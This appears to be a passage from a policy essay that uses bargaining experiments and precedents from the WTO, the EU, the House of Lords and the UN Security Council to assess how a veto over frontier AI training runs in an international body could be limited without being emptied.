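Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested what a veto is worth when nobody has a sincere objection. They used the same kind of game as Miller and Vanberg, in which a group divides a sum of money that shrinks after each failed vote. Each group had three members and needed two votes to pass a split, but in some groups one member had a veto, so no split could pass without that member's vote. Sung (2007), in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, the dissertation on which the paper is based, distinguishes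 "urgent" committees, which lost 50 percent of the money after each failed vote, from "non-urgent" ones, which lost 5 percent.

A selfish and patient veto holder should do very well in bargaining over a project, because it can keep refusing until someone gives in. In the model in *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1994), members without a veto earn nothing.

The real veto players did well, but not as well as theory predicted. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) reports figures from an early draft of the study for groups that lost only 5 percent. In deals that paid just two members, the veto player got 62 percent of the money when it made the proposal, against a predicted 92 percent, and 52 percent when it received one, against a predicted 80 percent. Only 54 percent of the groups agreed in the first round, and the average group took 1.95 rounds.

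The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports that groups with a veto player took longer to agree than groups without one, especially when delay cost little. Most of the extra delay came from failed proposals by members without a veto. When delay was costly, those members accepted smaller shares. An additional treatment separated the right to propose from the right to block, and the right to block mattered more.

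Drouvelis and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the 120 points at stake didn't shrink. With a veto player, 51 percent of the groups agreed in the first round, compared with 73 percent without one. Participants played ten games, and the groups with a veto player became slower to agree with practice. Veto players earned an average of 70 points over the whole session and 79 in the last four games. By then, they had learned that they could wait, and they rejected every offer of 40 points, an equal share.

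The researchers also added a fourth member with one vote, which gave the other three enough votes to pass a proposal without the strong player. They did so in only 19 of 160 games, but the strong player's average earnings still fell to 53 points. Even when it made a deal with one of the original members, it got about 66 points instead of 77 in the last four games. The possibility of being bypassed was evidently enough to weaken the veto holder.

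An authorizing body would vote many times, and earlier concessions could become the starting point for later ones. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies a committee in which the last agreed division stays in force until members agree on another. In the equilibrium Nunnari describes, the veto player eventually gets almost everything, though it must share some gains with a partner along the way. In the laboratory tests, the veto player's share rose over time, and it rose faster in less patient committees. But *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* finds an equilibrium in which patient members without a veto protect each other if they start with large enough shares.

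Unlike a rival that is catching up, none of these participants could profit from the delay itself. In an experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, described in the 2020 survey, every second of discussion raised the risk that the game would end without a deal. Groups that needed unanimity talked longer and failed more often, especially when some members would get more than others if the talks failed. Those unequal payoffs are closer to the position of a developer state and a rival.

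### The missing trade judges

The United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. Members fill the seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body by consensus, so one member can block an appointment. An appeal needs three judges, and by December 11, 2019 only one was left. In EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026), the European Union says guaranteed access to binding dispute settlement with a right of appeal ended on that date.

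A government that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges, and the ruling doesn't take effect while the appeal is pending. On February 24, 2026, the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed to it a ruling against some US tax credits (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On June 23, it blocked appointments for the 98th time, again refusing a request from 130 members (Kanth (2026), *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

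The United States complains that the judges exceeded their powers and broke procedural rules, and the complaint may well be sincere. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, notes that the Biden administration kept the block that the first Trump administration had begun, and wanted to consider the future of appeals as part of wider reform talks. The United States hasn't offered to lift the block in return for an unrelated favor. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative again refuses to support the appointments because its "fundamental concerns" remain.

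In 2019 other members tried to fix the stated problem by drafting principles that restated the limits on the judges' powers. The United States rejected the draft and asked why the judges had ignored those limits. The question was reasonable, but no new text could answer it. Whatever its motives, the United States gains from the deadlock whenever it loses a case, so it has little reason to compromise.

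In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others partly replaced the appeals process they had lost by setting up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. The arbitrators issued their first ruling in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The United States hasn't joined, so the arrangement can't bind it.

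Members of an AI body would find it harder to replace a blocked authorization. Two governments can agree to arbitrate their own dispute without involving anyone else, but a developer state wants the body to provide its rival's promise to leave its project alone, and only the rival can make that promise.

### Hungary and the money for Ukraine

Hungary's use of its veto in the European Union comes closer to hostage-taking. In December 2023, EU leaders wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine and give it €50 billion over four years. Any of the 27 member governments could block either decision. At the time, the EU was withholding tens of billions of euros from Hungary, mainly over concerns about its courts and corruption.

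On December 13, the day before the leaders met, the European Commission released about €10 billion of this money. At the summit, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks, and then vetoed the €50 billion. The next morning he told Hungarian state radio that Hungary should get all of its frozen funds, not half or a quarter.

Orbán had also given reasons for opposing the aid itself, but his demand for Hungary's own money was unrelated to them. It is less clear whether the Commission released the money to get his cooperation. The Commission said it did so because Hungary had carried out the required court reforms. Many members of the European Parliament didn't believe this was the only reason, and in March 2024 Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

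The other 26 governments spent the next few weeks preparing to act without him. They could have lent Ukraine money outside the EU budget, backed by national guarantees, but this would have been slower and required approval from some national parliaments. In late January, the Financial Times reported on a document by EU officials that discussed cutting off Hungary's funds and frightening away its investors. EU officials said it was only a background note.

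On February 1, 2024, Orbán accepted the full €50 billion in aid. He had wanted an annual vote on it, which would have given him a new veto each year, but he got an annual debate and a possible review after two years. His veto had delayed the decision by seven weeks, and the summit released no further money to Hungary.

Hungary later blocked about €6.6 billion in EU repayments to governments that had sent weapons to Ukraine. The other member states instead bought arms with profits from frozen Russian assets, using a procedure that they argued did not require Hungary's vote. In October 2024, the EU approved, by qualified majority, a loan to Ukraine of up to €35 billion.

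Hungary lost leverage as the other members found alternatives, much as the strong player did when Drouvelis and colleagues added a fourth member. A developer state's main alternative is to build outside the body, as the deep-sea mining company tried to do when it applied for an American permit. A rival could still sabotage such a project, whereas Hungary could not stop the other 26 members from lending their own money.

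### How much extraction an agreement can survive

A state that keeps paying ransoms may eventually break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when a state would do so. Two blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and each can keep to the rules or secretly violate them. Once one discovers a violation by the other, both abandon the agreement and race. The agreement is stable if

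U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < U(C).

U(C) is the value of continuing to cooperate, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1, and U(W) is the value of winning the race. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it defects first. Losing the race and a catastrophe both count as 0. If each side would detect a violation quickly, P(W|D) stays close to 50 percent, because defecting first gives hardly any head start.

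Aarne and Petrie use a U(W) of 1.5, a compromise between states that want as much power as they can get and states that are mostly content with what they have. They use 0.1 for P(doom). In a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more, and Aarne and Petrie assume that the danger would be greater without coordination. With these values, the left side is 1.35 times P(W|D), so a state gains by defecting only if it expects at least a 74 percent chance of winning.

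Aarne and Petrie's model can easily be extended to hostage-taking, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose ransoms and delays cut the developer state's value of cooperating from 1 to 0.8. The state would then defect if its chance of winning were above 0.8/1.35, or 59 percent. The table shows other cases, including one in which victory is worth 2. P(doom) is 0.1 throughout.

| Developer state's value of cooperating | Chance of winning at which it defects, if U(W) = 1.5 | The same, if U(W) = 2 |
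|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 33% |

If U(W) is 1.5, the agreement fails once the value of cooperating drops below 0.675, even if defecting first brings no advantage and each side is equally likely to win the race. If U(W) is 2, it fails below 0.9, so a veto holder can extract very little before the agreement fails.

Fear of a catastrophe would help to hold the agreement together. By the inequality, a state that was certain to win would still cooperate if P(doom) were above 1 − U(C)/U(W). This is 33 percent when cooperation is worth 1 and 47 percent when it is worth 0.8. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

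A concession also makes the agreement more valuable to the rival, which might otherwise defect. But the developer state is usually ahead, so it has the better chance of winning a race and is harder to keep in the agreement. If its chance is 70 percent, it needs cooperation to be worth at least 0.945 and can give up only about 5 percent. A rival with an even chance would stay for 0.675. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state may have to offer the leader concessions to get it to join, whereas hostage-taking moves value from the leader to the lagging state.

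The figures depend on the assumptions behind them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If so, racing becomes more attractive, and the developer state would tolerate even less extraction than the table implies.

### Leverage as a merit

Some leverage may be desirable, because states could use it to obtain more safety or a fairer sharing of benefits, as Aarne and Petrie observed about expiring chip rules. A state that bears some of a project's risk but gets none of its profit has a good claim to compensation, and leverage may be its only way to get it.

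Compensation might even be necessary for good projects to go ahead. Anesi and Bowen, in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, model a committee that repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky reform. If some members have a veto, the committee's rules must allow enough redistribution between members for it to try risky reforms as often as it should. Banning side payments to prevent hostage-taking could therefore leave a veto holder with no reason to approve a project that would benefit the members as a whole.

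A veto holder's demands are easiest to justify when they concern the project itself. A rival that asks for better containment or for access to a model's medical uses is bargaining over the risks and benefits of the project it is voting on. A demand about tariffs or territory has no such justification, though a developer state might still prefer to meet it.

A veto is less convincing as a defense of weaker states in general, because only its holder gains the leverage. In the last game that Drouvelis and colleagues ran with a veto player, 15 of the 16 groups agreed on a split between the veto player and one partner that left the third member with nothing. A rival in AI development that held a veto could likewise bargain for its own share of the chips and approve a project that gave poorer countries none.

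## Ways to limit a veto without emptying it

Negotiators could narrow a veto to make it harder for a state to block projects just to extract concessions. But if the narrower veto protects a rival less than sabotage would, the rival will keep its malware. In the earlier model, the rival would give up sabotage only if its objection stopped a project at least 40 percent of the time. If the developer state obeys 80 percent of the body's refusals, the objection must lead to a refusal at least half the time.

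### Vetoing training but not deployment

One option is to give the rival a veto over new frontier training runs but not over the deployment of models the body has already approved. This prevents the most damaging kind of hold-up, which comes after the developer state has paid for the data center and the training run.

The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could enforce this division if the veto covered only research chips. The hardware might also permanently allow some workloads, such as running a model that had proved safe, once the relevant authorities had approved them.

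The rival would still need protection against an intelligence recursion, which could begin when a company deploys an approved model inside its own laboratory. The exemption should cover a list of ordinary uses and leave large-scale AI research under the veto. A model might also prove more dangerous than anyone expected when the body authorized its training. The body could specify in the authorization which tests the model must pass before deployment, and the veto would return if the model failed them.

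France has proposed limiting the UN Security Council veto by subject. According to a United Nations summary of a General Assembly debate, France wants the five permanent members to suspend their vetoes voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity, which would not require changing the Charter. France had not used its veto for 30 years, so it would give up little. The five have not jointly adopted the idea, and a voluntary pledge would probably fail when a permanent member most wanted to use its veto.

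### Objections on listed grounds

The treaty could list the dangers that justify an objection, such as loss of control or a threat to nuclear deterrents, and have independent experts review each objection. A rival could then no longer openly block a training run over tariffs. The reviewers could also examine secret evidence that neither government would show the other, which would make it easier to tell sincere objections from tactical ones.

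Suppose the reviewers uphold 80 percent of sincere objections and 20 percent of tactical ones, and the developer state obeys 80 percent of refusals. A sincere objection then stops the project 64 percent of the time, well above the rival's minimum. If the developer state's allies choose the reviewers, and those reviewers uphold only 40 percent of sincere objections, the figure falls to 32 percent and the rival does not give up its threats.

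The choice of reviewers therefore matters as much as the list of dangers. If a majority of the council appoints them, the rival has roughly the protection it would have under majority rule. Each side could instead name one reviewer and let those two choose a third, as in many commercial arbitrations, but the two might never agree. If appointments required consensus, one member could keep the panel empty, as the United States has done with the WTO's appeal judges. The rival would have a reason to block appointments if objections stood while the panel was empty, and the developer state would have one if objections failed. It seems safer to agree on a long list of experts when the treaty is signed and draw reviewers from it by lot.

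The WTO limits the grounds on which a country may restrict food imports to protect health by requiring a scientific basis. In 1998 its appeal judges ruled that Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The European Union kept the ban anyway, and the United States and Canada responded with tariffs. A rival that lost a technical review might similarly refuse to accept the result and respond with something more harmful than a trade barrier.

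The list would also be hard to write precisely. Human reviewers can work with vaguer language than a chip can, but vagueness gives them more discretion, and both governments would know this when they argued over appointments.

### The House of Lords and the power to delay

A veto can also delay a project for a fixed period and then lapse. Britain's House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, has had this kind of veto since 1911, after it blocked the government's budget in 1909. According to the Institute for Government, the principle behind the change is that the Lords may ask the elected House of Commons to think again, but the Commons should ultimately get its way.

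Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains that if the Lords do not pass a bill, the Commons can pass it again in the next session of Parliament and send it for royal assent without the Lords' agreement. At least a year must separate two specified stages of the bill in the Commons, and the Lords must receive it at least a month before each session ends. In effect, the Lords can delay a bill for at least 13 months. They can delay bills that deal only with taxes and spending for no more than one month, and the Speaker of the Commons decides which bills qualify.

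The second bill must be identical to the first, except for changes required by the passage of time and amendments the Lords made the first time. An AI treaty could copy this condition. The developer state could then add safeguards the rival had requested, but it could not use the delay to prepare a larger run and then claim approval for it.

The Commons has used the full procedure only seven times, including for the War Crimes Act 1991 and the Hunting Act 2004. On three other occasions, the Lords agreed to a bill after the government reintroduced it. The threat of the procedure matters more than its use. The Hansard Society notes that the Lords often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can eventually overrule them, though nobody can say how frequently this happens.

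But a narrow majority can disappear during a delay. In 2025 the Commons passed a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales by 23 votes, but it ran out of time in the Lords. Supporters suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled the bill again, according to ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026). In September 2026, however, the Commons itself rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, as Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports. If an AI project had to win a second vote after a delay, a rival could use that time to persuade members to change their votes.

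The Commons also used the procedure that limited the Lords' power to reduce that power further. In 1949 it used the 1911 Act to pass an act that shortened the delay from three sessions to two. Some constitutional lawyers doubted that this was legal, according to the House of Lords Library, but Britain's highest court upheld it in 2005. A rival that accepted a twelve-month delay would want a guarantee that the other members could not later cut it to three months.

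### A training run that takes four months

Suppose a rival fears a training run that takes four months and cannot be undone once it finishes. Without a veto, the run finishes four months after the developer state is ready to start. A veto that delays the start by three months moves the finish to month seven, and one that delays it by twelve months moves the finish to month sixteen. An absolute veto prevents the run.

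The delay helps the rival only if something useful happens in the meantime. The developer state might agree to better safeguards, the rival might find a defense, or other members might change their votes. Suppose the chance of such a remedy is r in each month, and that a remedy removes the danger completely if it arrives before the run finishes. Without a delay, the chance that no remedy arrives in time is (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>. With a delay of D months, it is (1 − r)<sup>D + 4</sup>. The delay therefore prevents a share

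b = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>D</sup>

of the harm that the rival would otherwise expect. The table assumes that the developer state obeys the veto.

| Monthly chance of a remedy | Three-month delay | Twelve-month delay | Absolute veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| 20% | 49% | 93% | 100% |

If the monthly chance of a remedy is 5 percent, the rival needs a delay of about ten months to reach its minimum of 40 percent. A twelve-month delay is long enough, but three months is far too short. If no remedy is possible, even a twelve-month delay leaves the rival no better off than having no veto, because the same harm arrives a year later.

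A lapsing veto can also be worthless if the delay starts too early. If the developer state applies on the first day of a four-month data center build, a three-month delay expires before the run could begin, so the veto has no effect. A twelve-month delay holds up the run by only eight months, which prevents 34 percent of the expected harm at a 5 percent monthly chance. The rival would want the delay to start when the data center is ready, but the developer state has good reason to want a decision before it builds.

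Allowing states to delay a project but not block it limits how much they can extort. If each month of delay costs the developer state 2 percent of the project's value, it would pay at most 6 percent to avoid a three-month delay and 24 percent to avoid a twelve-month one. In the earlier model, the limit under an absolute veto was 70 percent. But some rivals only want to delay the project to catch up, and this rule would give them up to a year for each run without having to show that the run is dangerous.

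The body could require more support to keep a project blocked. One objector might get three months and two might get twelve, while the usual blocking minority of four could stop the project permanently. Suppose the rival has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one ally and a 40 percent chance of finding three. At a monthly chance of 5 percent, its expected protection is

0.3 × 14% + 0.3 × 46% + 0.4 × 100% = 58%.

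If the developer state obeys 80 percent of the time, this falls to 46 percent, which is still enough. An isolated rival would get only the three months.

### A second objector

The treaty could require two states to object before a project stops. A state that objected only to extract a concession would then need a partner, and the developer state would have to win over only one of the two. Because either might settle first, neither could safely hold out for a very large concession.

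Three of the disputes described earlier would have ended differently under this rule if the members had voted the same way. Russia alone opposed the plan for research fishing off East Antarctica, the United States alone blocks the appointment of WTO judges, and Hungary alone vetoed the €50 billion for Ukraine. The Antarctic protected areas would still have failed, because Russia and China both opposed them.

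A rival needs a partner that will back its sincere objections at least half the time. China could probably rely on Russia, which has its own reasons to fear American superintelligence, and the United States has many allies that might join an objection to a Chinese run. The rule would do much less for a capable state with few allies. A poor country with nothing at stake might also sell its support as the second objector. Negotiators could prevent this by accepting second objections only from states that can build frontier AI or disrupt it, though that would leave some rivals without a possible partner.

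Requiring too many objectors makes the veto worthless. Aarne and Petrie describe a licensing system in which a chip keeps running if any one of several major states signs its license, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. If the developer state is one of the signatories, it can license its own chips and its rival has no veto. A council of two has the same problem if both members must object, since the applicant won't object to its own project.

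### A limited stock of objections

Each member could receive a fixed number of objections per period, so that using one would leave fewer for later projects. Suppose a rival has one objection to use across four projects, and the harm from each project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The rival learns the harm from a project only when that project comes up.

If the rival still has its objection at the last project, it will use it, which prevents an average harm of 50. With two projects left, it should therefore object to the first only if the harm is above 50. If V<sub>t</sub> is the average harm that one objection prevents when t projects remain, then

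V<sub>t</sub> = (100² + V<sub>t−1</sub>²) / 200.

This gives 50, 62.5, 69.5 and 74.2 for one to four projects. With four projects, the rival should block the first only if that project would do more than 69.5 points of harm.

Suppose the rival threatens to block a first project that would harm it by only 10 points unless the developer state pays. If the developer state refuses, carrying out the threat would prevent 10 points of harm but use up an objection worth 69.5, so the threat isn't credible. With an unlimited veto, the rival could carry out the threat without using up an objection.

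The stock of objections must still be large enough to protect the rival. One objection prevents 37 percent of the total expected harm, two prevent 66 percent and three prevent 87 percent. If the developer state obeys only 80 percent of refusals, one objection prevents 30 percent of the harm and two prevent 53 percent. In this example, the rival would need to be able to block half of the projects.

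A developer state might try to exhaust a rival's stock of objections by submitting alarming projects that it didn't much want. A fee or a limit on applications would discourage this. The rival should also be able to carry unused objections over to the next period. If they expired, it would have no reason to save them in the last weeks and could use them for extortion.

Economists have tested a related system called storable votes, in which members can save votes for the decisions they care about most. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), groups of two, three or six students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote for each proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer privately assigned each student a random gain or loss from each proposal, and the side that cast more votes won.

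On average, groups of two did 38 percent better than they would have with one vote per proposal. Groups of six did 4 percent better, and groups of three did 3 percent worse. The method helped pairs most because two people with one vote each always tie when they disagree, and the computer broke ties at random. Few students followed the best strategy exactly, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to capture 93 percent of the available gain.

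A rival in an AI body might always be in the minority. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) studied groups in which three members always opposed the other two. The minority would never have won under ordinary majority voting. With storable votes, it won 20 to 25 percent of decisions when everyone on the same side had the same stakes, and about 15 percent when their stakes differed. Both figures are below the 40 percent the rival needs. The gap is smaller than it looks because the minority tended to win the decisions it cared about most, but storable votes alone would probably not persuade a rival to give up its threats.

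The researchers knew of no institution that had used storable votes in their pure form. The students were also dividing small sums of money, and a government might find it much harder to save its votes if it thought the next project could be the last it ever voted on.

### Explaining a veto in public

Since 2022, a veto in the UN Security Council has led to a debate in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted this rule without a vote on April 26, 2022, and held the first such debate on June 8, after a veto by China and Russia, according to Arrocha Olabuenaga's *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of the veto, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself, and the debate doesn't change the result.

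Permanent members have continued to use their vetoes. The Assembly discussed the growing number of vetoes in April 2024 (UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024)). In November 2024, vetoes stopped resolutions on Sudan and Gaza within a week (United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*). China and Russia vetoed a resolution on the Middle East on April 7, 2026, and the Assembly debated it nine days later, according to a table from United Nations University. On October 1, the Assembly discussed another Chinese and Russian veto, of a panel of experts on Iran sanctions (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). It was due to meet again on November 10 over a Russian veto (Le Matin's *ONU : l’Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* (2026)).

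Governments may have avoided some vetoes because they didn't want to defend them, and nobody can count those. But the rule clearly hasn't stopped determined states.

A duty to give reasons would be more useful in an AI body if the reasons were kept on record, because the record would make it easier to prove that a rival kept changing its objections to delay a project. The body could also refuse to hear a new objection that the rival could have raised the first time. The rival would keep its full veto, though it would have some difficulty explaining objections based on secret intelligence. It could show that evidence to a few cleared reviewers.

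However, publicity could make a compromise harder. A government that has publicly called a training run a threat to humanity will find it embarrassing to approve the run a month later, even if the developer state has fixed the problem.

### Overriding a veto

The remaining option is to let a very large majority, or a different organ, overrule the veto. In a ten-member body, an override might take nine votes. The rival could still block the project if one other member withheld its support, so blocking would take two members, as it does when the treaty requires two objections. But a member that does nothing helps the developer state under the two-objection rule and helps the rival under the nine-vote override.

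The UN General Assembly gave itself a role of the second kind in November 1950, through the Uniting for Peace resolution. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council that August and could veto further action on Korea. Under the resolution, if a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. Either a majority of UN members or nine members of the Council can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto that decision.

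In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on the Suez crisis. The General Assembly then met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the vote. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting. More recently, a veto ended the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* argues from earlier precedents that the Assembly can preserve such operations.

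An override would be more dangerous to a rival state in an AI body than it is at the UN. The General Assembly can only recommend action, so other states still have to decide whether to send troops or impose sanctions. In an AI body, the developer state could start its training run as soon as the second organ approved it, without help from any other state.

The membership of the second organ would therefore matter a great deal. In 1950 the United States could count on a comfortable majority in the Assembly, which then had 60 members. It lost that majority as former colonies joined. If a state designed an override to defeat its rival's vetoes, other members might later use it to defeat that state's vetoes.

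### A rival that fears for its survival

The strongest objection to all these limits is that no state will let others overrule it when its survival is at stake. Russia makes a similar argument about the UN. In October 2026 its deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, rejected portrayals of the veto as a defect or a procedural obstacle, according to РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026). She said the founders included the veto to take account of the permanent members' positions, and that it had become a guarantee against new global threats.

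The best reply is that a rival doesn't have complete protection now, since its malware may fail and its missiles may hit the wrong building. In the earlier model, the rival's minimum b was s − c/H, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds and H is the harm the rival fears. As H grows, c/H approaches zero and the minimum rises from 0.4 toward 0.6, the value of s, but never above it. A rival that fears for its survival should therefore demand a stronger vote, but it has no reason to reject every override unless its sabotage is certain to work.

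This higher minimum would still rule out many of the limits. If the developer state obeys 80 percent of refusals, the rival's objection must now produce a refusal 75 percent of the time. A twelve-month delay is enough only if remedies are fairly likely to arrive. A limit of two objections for every four projects is too low. A rule that requires a second objector meets the minimum if the rival has a very dependable ally, and a technical review meets it if the reviewers rarely reject a sincere objection.

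The reply also depends on governments weighing the odds carefully, which they may not do. Many leaders would rather rely on a weapon they control than accept a legal duty to stand aside after losing a vote, even if the weapon is less likely to work. The weaker promise described earlier would help, because it leaves the rival free to threaten any project approved over its objection. But the developer state would then get no security for the projects its rival fears most.

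A capable rival would therefore probably insist on an absolute veto over a few kinds of project, such as an intelligence recursion, and might accept limits on its veto over the rest. Britain has a precedent for this too. The Commons cannot use the Parliament Act to extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Lords still have a full veto over a bill that would let a government postpone an election. An AI treaty with a similar veto would need to protect the list of covered projects from the override procedure. Otherwise the other members could shorten the list, as the Commons shortened the time the Lords could delay a bill in 1949.
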